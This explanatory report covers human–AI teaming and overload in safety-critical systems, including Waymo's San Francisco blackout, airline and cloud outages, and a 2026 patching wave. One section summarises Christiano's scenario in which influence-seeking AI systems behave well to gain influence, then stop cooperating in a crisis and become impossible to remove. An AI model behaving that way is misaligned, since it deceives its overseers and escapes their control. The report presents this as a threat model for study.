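Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) presents two of these features as minimum requirements for using AI where safety is at stake. Developers should test people and AI together, both when the AI performs well and when it performs badly.

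The flight-planning study shows why designers can't rely on their own predictions. Layton and colleagues expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't foresee that this would matter in their first case, where most pilots who drew their own routes stayed farther from the storm. They admitted that, like the pilots with automatic suggestions, they hadn't thought hard enough about the weather.

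Joint activity testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and designing the test cases takes expertise. Most of the Ohio State tests have had only 20 to 30 participants. Because the researchers choose the cases, a test can show how people respond to known kinds of failure but may miss ones nobody has thought of. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore warn against only fixing the faults a test reveals. They want designers to also help people recognize and recover from unexpected ones.

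### Measuring how people recover

A test can also follow people over time, to see whether they recover after the AI gets worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposed a method for this. It begins with people's normal performance *q*₀. After the AI deteriorates, performance in each later period *k* is *q*ₖ, and the score is the average of

*q*ₖ / *q*₀,

with any value above 1 counted as 1. A score of 1 means that people lost nothing, and a person who recovers quickly scores higher than one whose performance stays low.

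Liu tried the method on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 people in total. In one, participants chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, 80% of the advice was good during the first 20 rounds and only 20% during the last ten. Just before the change, these people chose a good move 69.6% of the time. In the next five rounds the figure fell to 20.8%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. In the last five it recovered to 32.8%. The score is

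(0.208/0.696 + 0.328/0.696) / 2 ≈ 0.385,

which means that they kept less than two-fifths of their normal performance. They hadn't become worse at chess, because the moves they chose before seeing the advice were about as good as before. They were following bad advice, and some of them were starting to notice. Ten rounds are too few to show whether they would have recovered fully, but only about 8% of those Liu could assess got back to at least 90% of their earlier level.

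In other studies, the AI was usually right but gave wrong advice on a few cases. Liu compared people's answers on those cases before and after they saw the advice.

| Task | People | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51% | 34% |
| Diagnosing skin conditions | 223 | 51% | 44% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47% | 46% |

The people diagnosing skin conditions averaged more than 15 years' experience in dermatology, which may be why they lost less than the people judging art. They kept a correct first answer about 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only about 10% of the time. In the art study too, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. An organization that tests only how well staff resist bad advice could reward people who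 ignore all advice.

People did much worse in some versions of the trip-planning task than in others, but most of the difference was already there in their first answers, before they saw the advice. Without those first answers, the whole difference could be mistaken for the effect of bad advice.

In the remaining study, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance on logic problems. Among those who had judged themselves badly, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But they did no better when the AI misled them. A company that trains its staff to judge their own performance should therefore check whether the training also helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

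Liu's method is new, and all five studies were designed for other purposes. Liu had also examined their data while developing the method. The next step would be to choose the measures in advance and see whether they predict who copes with a failure at work. A realistic test for the city would be a simulation in which the service deliberately mislabels some calls. It would record how long clerks take to notice and how well they handle the calls after that.

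### Keeping people able to take over

In several studies, people stayed alert because of how their work with the AI was organized. In a field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI help of varying quality. According to the HBS AI Institute, recruiters whose AI was clearly imperfect spent more time on each application, checked the AI's claims and learned its weaknesses, while those with better AI worked faster and delegated more. Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend using worse AI on purpose, which would give up the benefits of better AI on ordinary days. A company could instead give staff an up-to-date list of the kinds of cases its AI gets wrong.

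Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Liu and colleagues discuss an experiment with 199 participants in which screens designed to force more active reasoning reduced overreliance on AI compared with simple explanations, though people liked these screens less. Asking clerks to choose a category before they see the AI's label would avoid the early suggestion that influenced pilots and dispatchers, but it would add time to every call. The city could limit the extra step to a random sample of calls and any that mention health or fire.

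General resilience training is less promising. Liu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies of workplace programs that found a small average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 58% of untrained people. At later follow-ups the benefit had shrunk to 0.07 standard deviations, which would put that person ahead of about 53%. These programs weren't designed to teach people to take over from AI, so practicing the actual task might work better, but the decline suggests that one course won't be enough.

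Organizations can also improve the handover itself. When one pilot passes control to another, the second confirms taking it. Automation could likewise warn people before it disconnects and, where it can safely keep running, wait until somebody accepts control. The city's service could give the clerk a short summary of what the caller said, what it told the caller and why it is passing on the call. The clerk should also hear the problem from the caller, because the summary could repeat the service's mistake.

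To keep skills from fading, Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests periodically taking away people's access to AI. Bainbridge similarly advised that operators run the plant by hand for part of every shift. This may reduce output less than managers expect. If AI helps staff resolve 15% more issues per hour, as it did for the customer support agents, working without it for one hour in ten would reduce their total output by about 1.3%. The city would have to include some difficult calls in that hour, since clerks who practice only on potholes won't be ready for questions about smoke and bottled oxygen.

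## What happens when the people in reserve are overloaded?

Even skilled people fall behind when too many cases reach them at once. The risk is greatest when many machines follow the same rule for requesting help, because an event that triggers a request from one is likely to trigger requests from the rest. This happened to a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2025, and the company and the city have published accounts of it.

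### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo were on the streets.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it first asks a remote assistant, a person in an operations center, to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for the answer. Remote assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, after which the assistant returns to a general pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That is enough as long as few cars need help at the same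 moment.

Waymo (2026) later gave its account to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

- From about noon, Waymo's cars met dark signals and crossed them without notable trouble, by the company's account.
- At 2:20 p.m. the first firefighters to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other crews.
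- At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters left for a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocked one of their units. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.
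- At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.
- Between 6 and 8 p.m. the city received more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

The last item mattered even though Waymo had already suspended service, because a suspension only prevents new trips and doesn't help a car already waiting in an intersection.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some reports mistakenly described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

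People had to retrieve the remaining cars in person. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 of these retrievals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson who said the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and police or fire crews retrieved two more. But the city's records show that emergency crews moved a car in at least four cases.

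The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This shows that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. It is weaker evidence of how well the fleet coped, because a crossing after a ten-minute wait may also count as a success, and because a few stops in bad places can do more harm than hundreds in safer ones.

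### How the overload reached 911

The city's own staff were already busy. 911 operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Most of these calls had nothing to do with Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers also made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo keeps for police, fire and ambulance crews. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

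SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. The agency thinks the true number was higher, because staff put their main work ahead of paperwork. It also admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout using its records.

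In Woods's theory, neighboring units can increase or reduce each other's capacity. Waymo ran short of people and unintentionally used up the time of dispatchers and firefighters on a day when they had little to spare. There had been a warning six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, while the city's emergency center was active. Dispatchers called the hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the phone and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

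### Why Waymo did not stop sooner

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. By December 2025, the same precaution applied to hundreds of cars in one city. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

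At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers said they hadn't immediately cancelled trips because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations. They also said the power company had been too optimistic about when the lights would come back. Both reasons are understandable, but they show how easily a company can postpone an expensive decision while its spare capacity runs out.

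Each car stopped when it was unsure and asked a person, which is roughly what supporters of safe limits recommend, although a car waiting in an intersection has hardly reached a minimal risk condition. The rule made sense for a single car, but its designers hadn't allowed for hundreds of cars following it at the same time.

### A model of the fleet

Waymo hasn't published how many requests its assistants received or how fast they answered. A simple model can still show why such a fleet might run well for hours and then stall. All the rates below are invented.

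A city has 1,500 driverless cars and 70 remote assistants. Each assistant answers two requests a minute, so together they answer 140 a minute. A moving car meets a dark traffic signal every two minutes, and some of those signals prompt a request. A car that sends a request stands still until it gets an answer.

If 10% of signals prompt a request, 1,500 moving cars make 1,500 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 75 requests a minute. The assistants are busy about half the time, and nearly every car keeps moving. At 30%, the same cars make 225 requests a minute, 85 more than the assistants can answer, so the queue grows.

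It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is standing still makes no new requests. The fleet settles when the cars that are still moving make exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer. If *C* is the number of answers per minute, *s* the number of dark signals a moving car meets per minute and *q* the share that prompts a request, the number of moving cars settles at

*M* = *C* / (*s* × *q*).

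With *C* = 140, *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, *M* is about 933, and the other 567 cars are stopped. The average length of a stop is the number of stopped cars divided by the number of answers per minute.

| Signals that prompt a request | Time per answer | Answers per minute (maximum) | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 seconds | 140 | 1,463 | 37 | 30 seconds |
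| 20% | 30 seconds | 140 | 1,400 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 25% | 30 seconds | 140 | 1,120 | 380 | 3 minutes |
| 30% | 30 seconds | 140 | 933 | 567 | 4 minutes |
| 30% | 1 minute | 70 | 467 | 1,033 | 15 minutes |

Until about a fifth of signals prompt a request, more requests make the assistants busier but hardly affect the traffic. A rise from 20% to 25% then nearly quadruples the number of stopped cars. In the last row, harder questions also double the time each answer takes, perhaps because the assistant has to make sense of a jammed intersection, and fewer than a third of the cars are moving.

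If the share jumps from 10% to 30%, about half of the eventual stoppages happen within five minutes, so a manager who waits for a long queue before acting will already have hundreds of cars stopped in the road.

The model doesn't reconstruct December 20. Its 1,500 cars would cross 7,000 dark signals in under ten minutes, while Waymo's cars took most of a day. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had prompted a request, the assistants would have received fewer than 120 requests a minute, which the model's staff could have handled. Waymo's real capacity to help its San Francisco cars was therefore probably well below 140 answers a minute. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or many assistants may have been helping cars in other cities. The model also leaves out cars blocking one another, which would make matters worse.

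### What Waymo changed and what it kept to itself

Since the blackout, Waymo has given its staff a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. At the March hearing, the company's representatives said they had also trained more people for the emergency hotline, improved staffing during major incidents and created a way to triage urgent problems.

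In the model, the first change lowers *q*, the share of signals that prompt a request. Bringing *q* from 30% back to 10% would solve the problem without extra assistants. This is the solution to overload under the capability view, and it looks like a good one for dark signals, but the next surge may have another cause.

Later events give some reason to worry about that. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars couldn't get through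 flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). It isn't clear that remote assistants were overloaded on either occasion, but instructions about dark signals wouldn't have helped with either.

Outsiders can't judge how large a surge Waymo could now absorb. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company refused to tell the regulator how many stops there had been, citing trade secrets. It released the number three weeks later. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at the March hearing declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when the company would have more capacity. Waymo had published a worldwide figure of about 70 assistants two weeks before the hearing.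 The representatives also gave no number for the extra staff hired for surges.

The most useful missing figure is how often driverless vehicles signal for human help. Senator Markey's staff asked seven companies that operate these vehicles, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without this figure, a city can't calculate how close a fleet is to stalling. Since July 1, 2026, California law has required these companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds, which is easy to check from outside.

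### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

At Southwest Airlines, each failure created more work for the people trying to fix it, whereas a stopped car makes no more requests. The case began with a winter storm just before Christmas 2022 and did not involve AI agents.

A winter storm in December 2022 forced Southwest Airlines to cancel many flights, which left pilots and flight attendants in the wrong cities. The airline's crew-scheduling program could repair ordinary disruptions but fell behind when many changes arrived quickly. Schedulers then tried to match crews to planes by hand. They often didn't know where the crews were, and crew members who phoned in to tell them waited on hold, sometimes for hours. By the time they had a plan, further cancellations had made it unusable. Southwest cancelled more than 16,000 flights over the holidays, while other airlines recovered within days.

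Replanning of this kind gets harder very quickly as changes speed up. Suppose that a plan takes *T* hours of work, that changes which ruin it arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and that the schedulers start again each time. The average time until they finish a plan is

(*e*^(*λT*) − 1) / *λ*.

A four-hour plan takes about five hours to finish if a ruinous change comes every eight hours on average. If one comes every two hours it takes about 13 hours, and if one comes every hour it takes 54. (Real schedulers can usually save part of the old plan, so the true effect is milder.)

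More schedulers might have shortened *T*, but they would still have needed the missing information about where the crews were. Southwest recovered by cutting its flying to about a third of its schedule for several days. This left fewer flights to plan and fewer things that could go wrong, and it gave crews and planes time to get back into position.

### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

People in reserve can also overload each other. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed along with Outlook, Teams, the Copilot AI assistant and other products. The outage was one of several large ones that month, lasting about 24 hours and affecting 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft blamed a Windows scalability defect introduced in July and said the outage was unrelated to a cyberattack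 or AI agents. Reuters obtained internal memos about the response and described them in *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (Claims Journal, 2026).

The defect made some of the servers that connect users to Exchange stop responding under heavy load. According to Microsoft (2026), it did no visible harm until November, when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) puts the reduction in capacity at 14%, which by itself gives each remaining server about 16% more work. It also reports that the failure spread to more than 80% of the affected group of servers.

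Microsoft sent its best engineers, but they couldn't maintain a shared understanding of what was happening. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and the data they needed for a diagnosis was scattered across several internal tracking systems. Amanda Silver, the vice president who oversees these products, called it a "fog of war". Spread evenly over 24 hours, 11,000 messages is one every eight seconds. Reading them all would have left an engineer little time for anything else, but anyone who followed only one chat could easily miss a discovery made in another.

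Adding people can make the overload worse. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, which is 45 for ten people and 1,225 for fifty. Woods and Patterson saw the need to consult and inform grow in the same way during the space shuttle's hydraulic leak, but Mission Control had practiced for it.

George Gerchow, a security executive, said in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) that poor coordination can turn a bug that should take hours to fix into a day-long outage. That is plausible, but Gerchow was commenting as an outsider, and nobody has published how many of the 24 hours went to confusion rather than repair.

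### Would AI diagnosis help?

Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour, and plans to use AI agents to help engineers interpret system health data. The plan suits the problem in one respect, because an agent can search many tracking systems at once and can read 11,000 messages. Claude already does similar searches for Anthropic's engineers. One agent that kept a running summary of the evidence, theories and decisions could replace much of the chatter.

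Agents could also add to the load on engineers. If every team's agent posts its own theory, engineers will have more messages to read and more wrong ideas to rule out. Palcuie observes that AI still struggles to tell a cause from a correlation. The defect had been in place for four months and the conditions that set it off were all normal, so an agent might well have blamed the maintenance or the Teams traffic. The outage also took down Copilot and disrupted Teams, so Microsoft would need to run the agents on systems that stay up when its main services fail.

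Faster diagnosis can only shorten part of an outage. In a separate recent incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems worldwide. With delays like that, even an instant diagnosis wouldn't get a service back within an hour unless engineers had some other way to restore it. The rest of Microsoft's plan looks more promising because it includes two measures that don't require anyone to know the cause first: load shedding, and dividing traffic by region so that a failure in one place doesn't spread.

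### Triage, shared answers and limits on requests

More staff would help in all these cases, up to a point. To keep up with requests from 30% of signals, the model fleet would need 113 assistants instead of 70, or 225 if each answer took a minute. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But extra assistants have to be ready within minutes. Organizations can also get more from their existing staff.

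Triage means answering the most harmful cases first. Suppose one request in 20 comes from a car that is blocking an ambulance or trapping other cars. In the model with 30% of signals, assistants receive seven such requests a minute and could answer them all almost at once. Everybody else's average wait of four minutes would grow by only about 11 seconds. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have lengthened Waymo's delays, though he says this is speculation. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free the cars in a particular order, which will be difficult for a company that handles each car separately.

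The sorting has to be fast. If assistants spent six seconds judging how urgent each request was before answering it, they could answer only 117 a minute, and the number of moving cars would fall from 933 to 778. Software could sort the requests instead. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that reads short messages from each car and rates from 0 to 10 how urgently a person should step in. On driving scenes with labels checked by people, it missed the need for intervention about 20% less often than an ordinary model given text descriptions. That is useful progress, but they have yet to show that it helps operators during a surge. Their scale also gives a 5 to a maneuver that is safe but inefficient, so a car that is standing safely but blocking a fire engine might get a 5, although the fire department would rate it a 10.

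Sharing answers reduces the number of questions. If 200 intersections are dark and an assistant makes one decision about each for all cars every ten minutes, that is 20 decisions a minute, no matter how many cars there are. Waymo's new blackout marking works similarly. So would a recorded message from the fire department on the city's phone line, which would let one person answer hundreds of callers. Engineers in an outage can share answers through a single record of what the team has found and decided, which one person keeps up to date.

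The drawback of sharing answers is that one mistake affects every car. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. If every car on that street had received the same answer, several might have passed the bus. Shared answers are safest for questions where conditions are the same for every car, and they should expire quickly. A car that detects something unusual, such as a police officer directing traffic, still needs to be able to request help separately.

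Limiting simultaneous requests keeps the queue from forming. When 30% of signals prompt a request, the model's assistants can support a little over 900 cars. If the company had sent 600 of its 1,500 cars away beforehand, about 840 of the remaining 900 would be moving at any moment, and about 60 would be waiting half a minute each. With all 1,500 on the road, 933 would be moving and 567 would be stuck. Removing 600 cars reduces the number of moving cars by about a tenth and the number of stopped cars by about 500. Southwest did much the same when it cut its schedule, but only after days of failure.

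The company has to set such a limit early. Waymo's new alert responds to a sudden rise in requests, when the model suggests the company may have only minutes to act. In the blackout, however, Waymo detected dark signals at about noon, and the surge came at about five. A rule to start sending cars away once a certain number of signals are dark would have let Waymo act during those hours, though it would lose some fares on days when the power soon returned.

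The cars also need somewhere to go. Waymo's facilities lost power during the blackout, and in July cars ran out of charge while they waited. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that fit the size of their fleets and test them in exercises with the city. A good exercise would cut power to the depot and the traffic lights at the same time, then measure how long a dispatcher waits on the hotline.

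## Do failures stay inside one organization?

When Waymo ran short of remote assistants in San Francisco, the city's dispatchers and firefighters lost time too, but the trouble stayed in one city. A failure can affect more organizations if connections carry it between them or if many of them share a weakness. Connections spread two large internet outages in 2025. A shared weakness may have contributed to a series of outages in November 2026, and shared weaknesses are also the main worry about organizations that rely on similar AI models.

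### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. He looked at how a system's parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and linear when trouble moves along a visible path. Coupling is tight when each step quickly forces the next, and loose when people have time to pause or find a substitute.

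| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power plant |

In a nuclear plant, small faults can combine in ways operators don't foresee and spread before they understand what is happening. Perrow called this a normal accident because it follows from how the system is built, not because it happens often. At Three Mile Island in 1979, where AI played no part, a valve stuck open while a control room light suggested it had closed, and operators cut back the water cooling the reactor. More safety devices may not help, since each adds another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought that managers of such plants faced a dilemma. They needed people on the spot who could improvise when parts interacted in complex ways, but they also needed strict central control because the parts were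 tightly coupled, so faults could spread quickly.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers replied that some organizations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants with very good safety records. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check each other's work and treat small errors as warnings.

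The two theories are hard to test against each other because Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organization has been lucky so far, and the critics can say that an organization with an accident wasn't highly reliable after all. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the history of US nuclear weapons, which have never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow. The Berkeley research is also less reassuring about failures that cross between organizations, because a bank and its cloud supplier don't have a single captain or a crew that trains together, as an aircraft carrier does.

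### Christiano's cascade of automation failures

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a failure of this kind across a whole society in *What failure looks like*, published in 2019. The scenario goes roughly like this:

1. Organizations hand more and more work to AI systems. Some of these systems have learned in training to seek influence, and they behave well because that is how they gain it.
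2. A shock arrives, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.
3. It pushes a few automated systems into conditions unlike their training data, and they go wrong.
4. Their failures make the disturbance larger, which pushes more systems outside familiar conditions.
5. Frightened people add to the failures as ordinary incentives break down.
6. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, because they now have more to gain from controlling what is left.

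Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If that number is *R* on average, and *R* is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 / (1 − *R*)

failures, counting the first. That is two when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the chain can continue until it runs out of connected systems. A shock can raise *R* by using up margins, since extra work that a system could absorb on an ordinary day may now saturate it.

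A large cascade can still be temporary. Gruetzemacher draws the line in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Christiano doesn't list what would make the damage permanent, but at least these conditions seem necessary:

- People can no longer provide essential services without the automation.
- Failures spread faster than people can isolate them.
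- Backups fail for the same reasons as the systems they replace.
- People can't make repairs without the systems that have failed.
- Something prevents a later recovery, such as AI systems that people can't remove.

Christiano considers the last of these the main difference between the scenario and a normal accident. He gives no probability for the scenario and says that any precise story of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true in its details.

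### Amazon's outage of October 20, 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power and software to other companies. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two automated processes that interfered with each other. Both were ordinary software, not AI agents.

Programs find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, by looking up its name in a directory. The machines behind that name change constantly, so one program keeps writing new plans for the directory, and three identical programs called Enactors apply them. The Enactors run independently in separate locations so updates continue if one fails.

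Late on October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's entry for northern Virginia, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan there, and the slow one overwrote it. The faster Enactor then deleted old plans as usual, including the one that had just gone into use. This left the entry empty and in a state no Enactor could repair. Running extra Enactors protected against one kind of failure but made another possible, a pattern Perrow would have recognized.

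Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had created a backlog elsewhere. EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, can start new ones only on physical machines with a current "lease", an internal record that its software must keep renewing. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. If 60,000 leases were waiting (an invented figure) and the software could process 1,000 a minute, the last one would take an hour. With a time limit of 30 minutes, half of the attempts would expire and rejoin the queue.

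AWS calls the failure "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it, so they tried several remedies before they emptied the queues by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines.

| Pacific time | What was failing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m.–2:25 a.m. | Connections to the database | The directory entry was empty |
| 2:25–5:28 a.m. | Starting new servers | Lease renewals kept timing out |
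| 5:28–10:36 a.m. | Network connections for new servers | Another program had a backlog of updates |
| 5:30 a.m.–2:09 p.m. | Some of the systems that distribute traffic | Automatic checks removed working machines |

The original fault lasted two hours and 37 minutes, and most services needed almost 12 more hours to recover. The automatic checks in the last row tested new servers before their network connections were ready, marked some of them as faulty and removed capacity. Engineers restored it by switching off the automatic response.

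The outage also affected services that companies might have counted on as a fallback. Callers to companies that use Amazon Connect for their call centers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in. If the city's AI phone service ran on AWS and passed calls to people through Connect, the automation and its human backup could have failed together. AWS's own support site moved to another region as planned but then locked out legitimate users. Its designers had planned for a supporting system to stop responding, but the system returned incorrect responses instead.

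Servers that were already running kept working. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell out of date.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Many websites send their traffic through Cloudflare, which speeds them up and blocks attacks. As part of this protection, a machine-learning model scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare sends all its machines a new file listing the "features", or traits of a request, that the model uses.

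Cloudflare's bot-detection model used a file that normally listed about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. On November 18, engineers changed the permissions in a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries, which pushed the file past the limit, according to Cloudflare (2025). On machines with the newest version of Cloudflare's software, the program that handles traffic crashed. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many people. The model hadn't made a mistake and no AI agent was involved, but the older software kept running while producing wrong answers, which is also what makes AI failures hard to notice.

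At first the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, because only part of the database had the new permissions. The network recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down. About three hours after the trouble began, engineers put an old file into the distribution system by hand and restarted the software. So many customers then tried to log in, some of them repeatedly, that the control panel was slow for another 50 minutes.

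The file's limit was more than three times normal use, and an error still exceeded it by making the file much larger in a single step. Sending the file to 1% of machines first, and waiting a few minutes, would have limited most of the damage to those machines. But Cloudflare distributes these files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, so any delay gives new attacks more time to work. The company now plans to check its own files as strictly as those from customers and to add switches that turn off a feature everywhere at once.

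### The patching wave of November 2026

Organizations face the same choice between speed and caution when they install patches, the updates that fix security flaws. AI has made such flaws much easier to find. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites an estimate that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with the work.

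Outages struck several large organizations, including Microsoft, within about a week. Some people suspected AI agents or hackers, but US officials said they had no indication that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The case that rushed patches caused the outages is stronger for some than for others. Microsoft's email failure, for example, had other stated causes.

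| Organization | Cause it gave | Evidence that patches contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Security patching | Its chief executive's statement |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | A senator's office linked patches to the bank outages |
| National Security Agency | None published | The same senator's office |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A router fault and heavy traffic on old equipment | General remarks by officials |
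| United Airlines | An unspecified technology problem | General remarks by officials |

Bank of America's outages have the clearest link to patching. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time patching for the glitches. For the National Security Agency, the link comes from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, whom Forlini quotes, and from a newspaper report about what Congress had heard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, qualifies the link with "reportedly". The aviation agency's failure did the most visible damage, with more than 12,000 cancelled flights, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, but its stated cause was a router problem, which doesn't point to a patch.

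Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quotes a congressional official who said organizations were installing "more than the system was designed for". The headline overstates AI's role, since in this account AI found the flaws and the rush to fix them caused the damage.

Simple arithmetic shows why the rush would matter. If each patch independently has a chance *p* of breaking something important, the chance that at least one of *n* patches does so is

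1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each patch has a one in a thousand chance of causing trouble, an organization that installs 60 patches has a 6% chance of trouble, and one that installs 1,200 has a 70% chance. If hurried testing doubles the risk per patch, the chance for 1,200 patches rises to 91%. These rates are invented, and the real number of risky changes is smaller because a single update often fixes many flaws. Unconnected organizations can therefore have failures at the same time, because they are all making unusual numbers of changes in the same weeks.

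Installing fewer patches would reduce the risk. The Straits Times reports that researchers knew of real attacks using only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use, and AI helps attackers too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the wave to closing a bridge to mend a crack, and told Forlini that it should pass once organizations have repaired the underlying problems.

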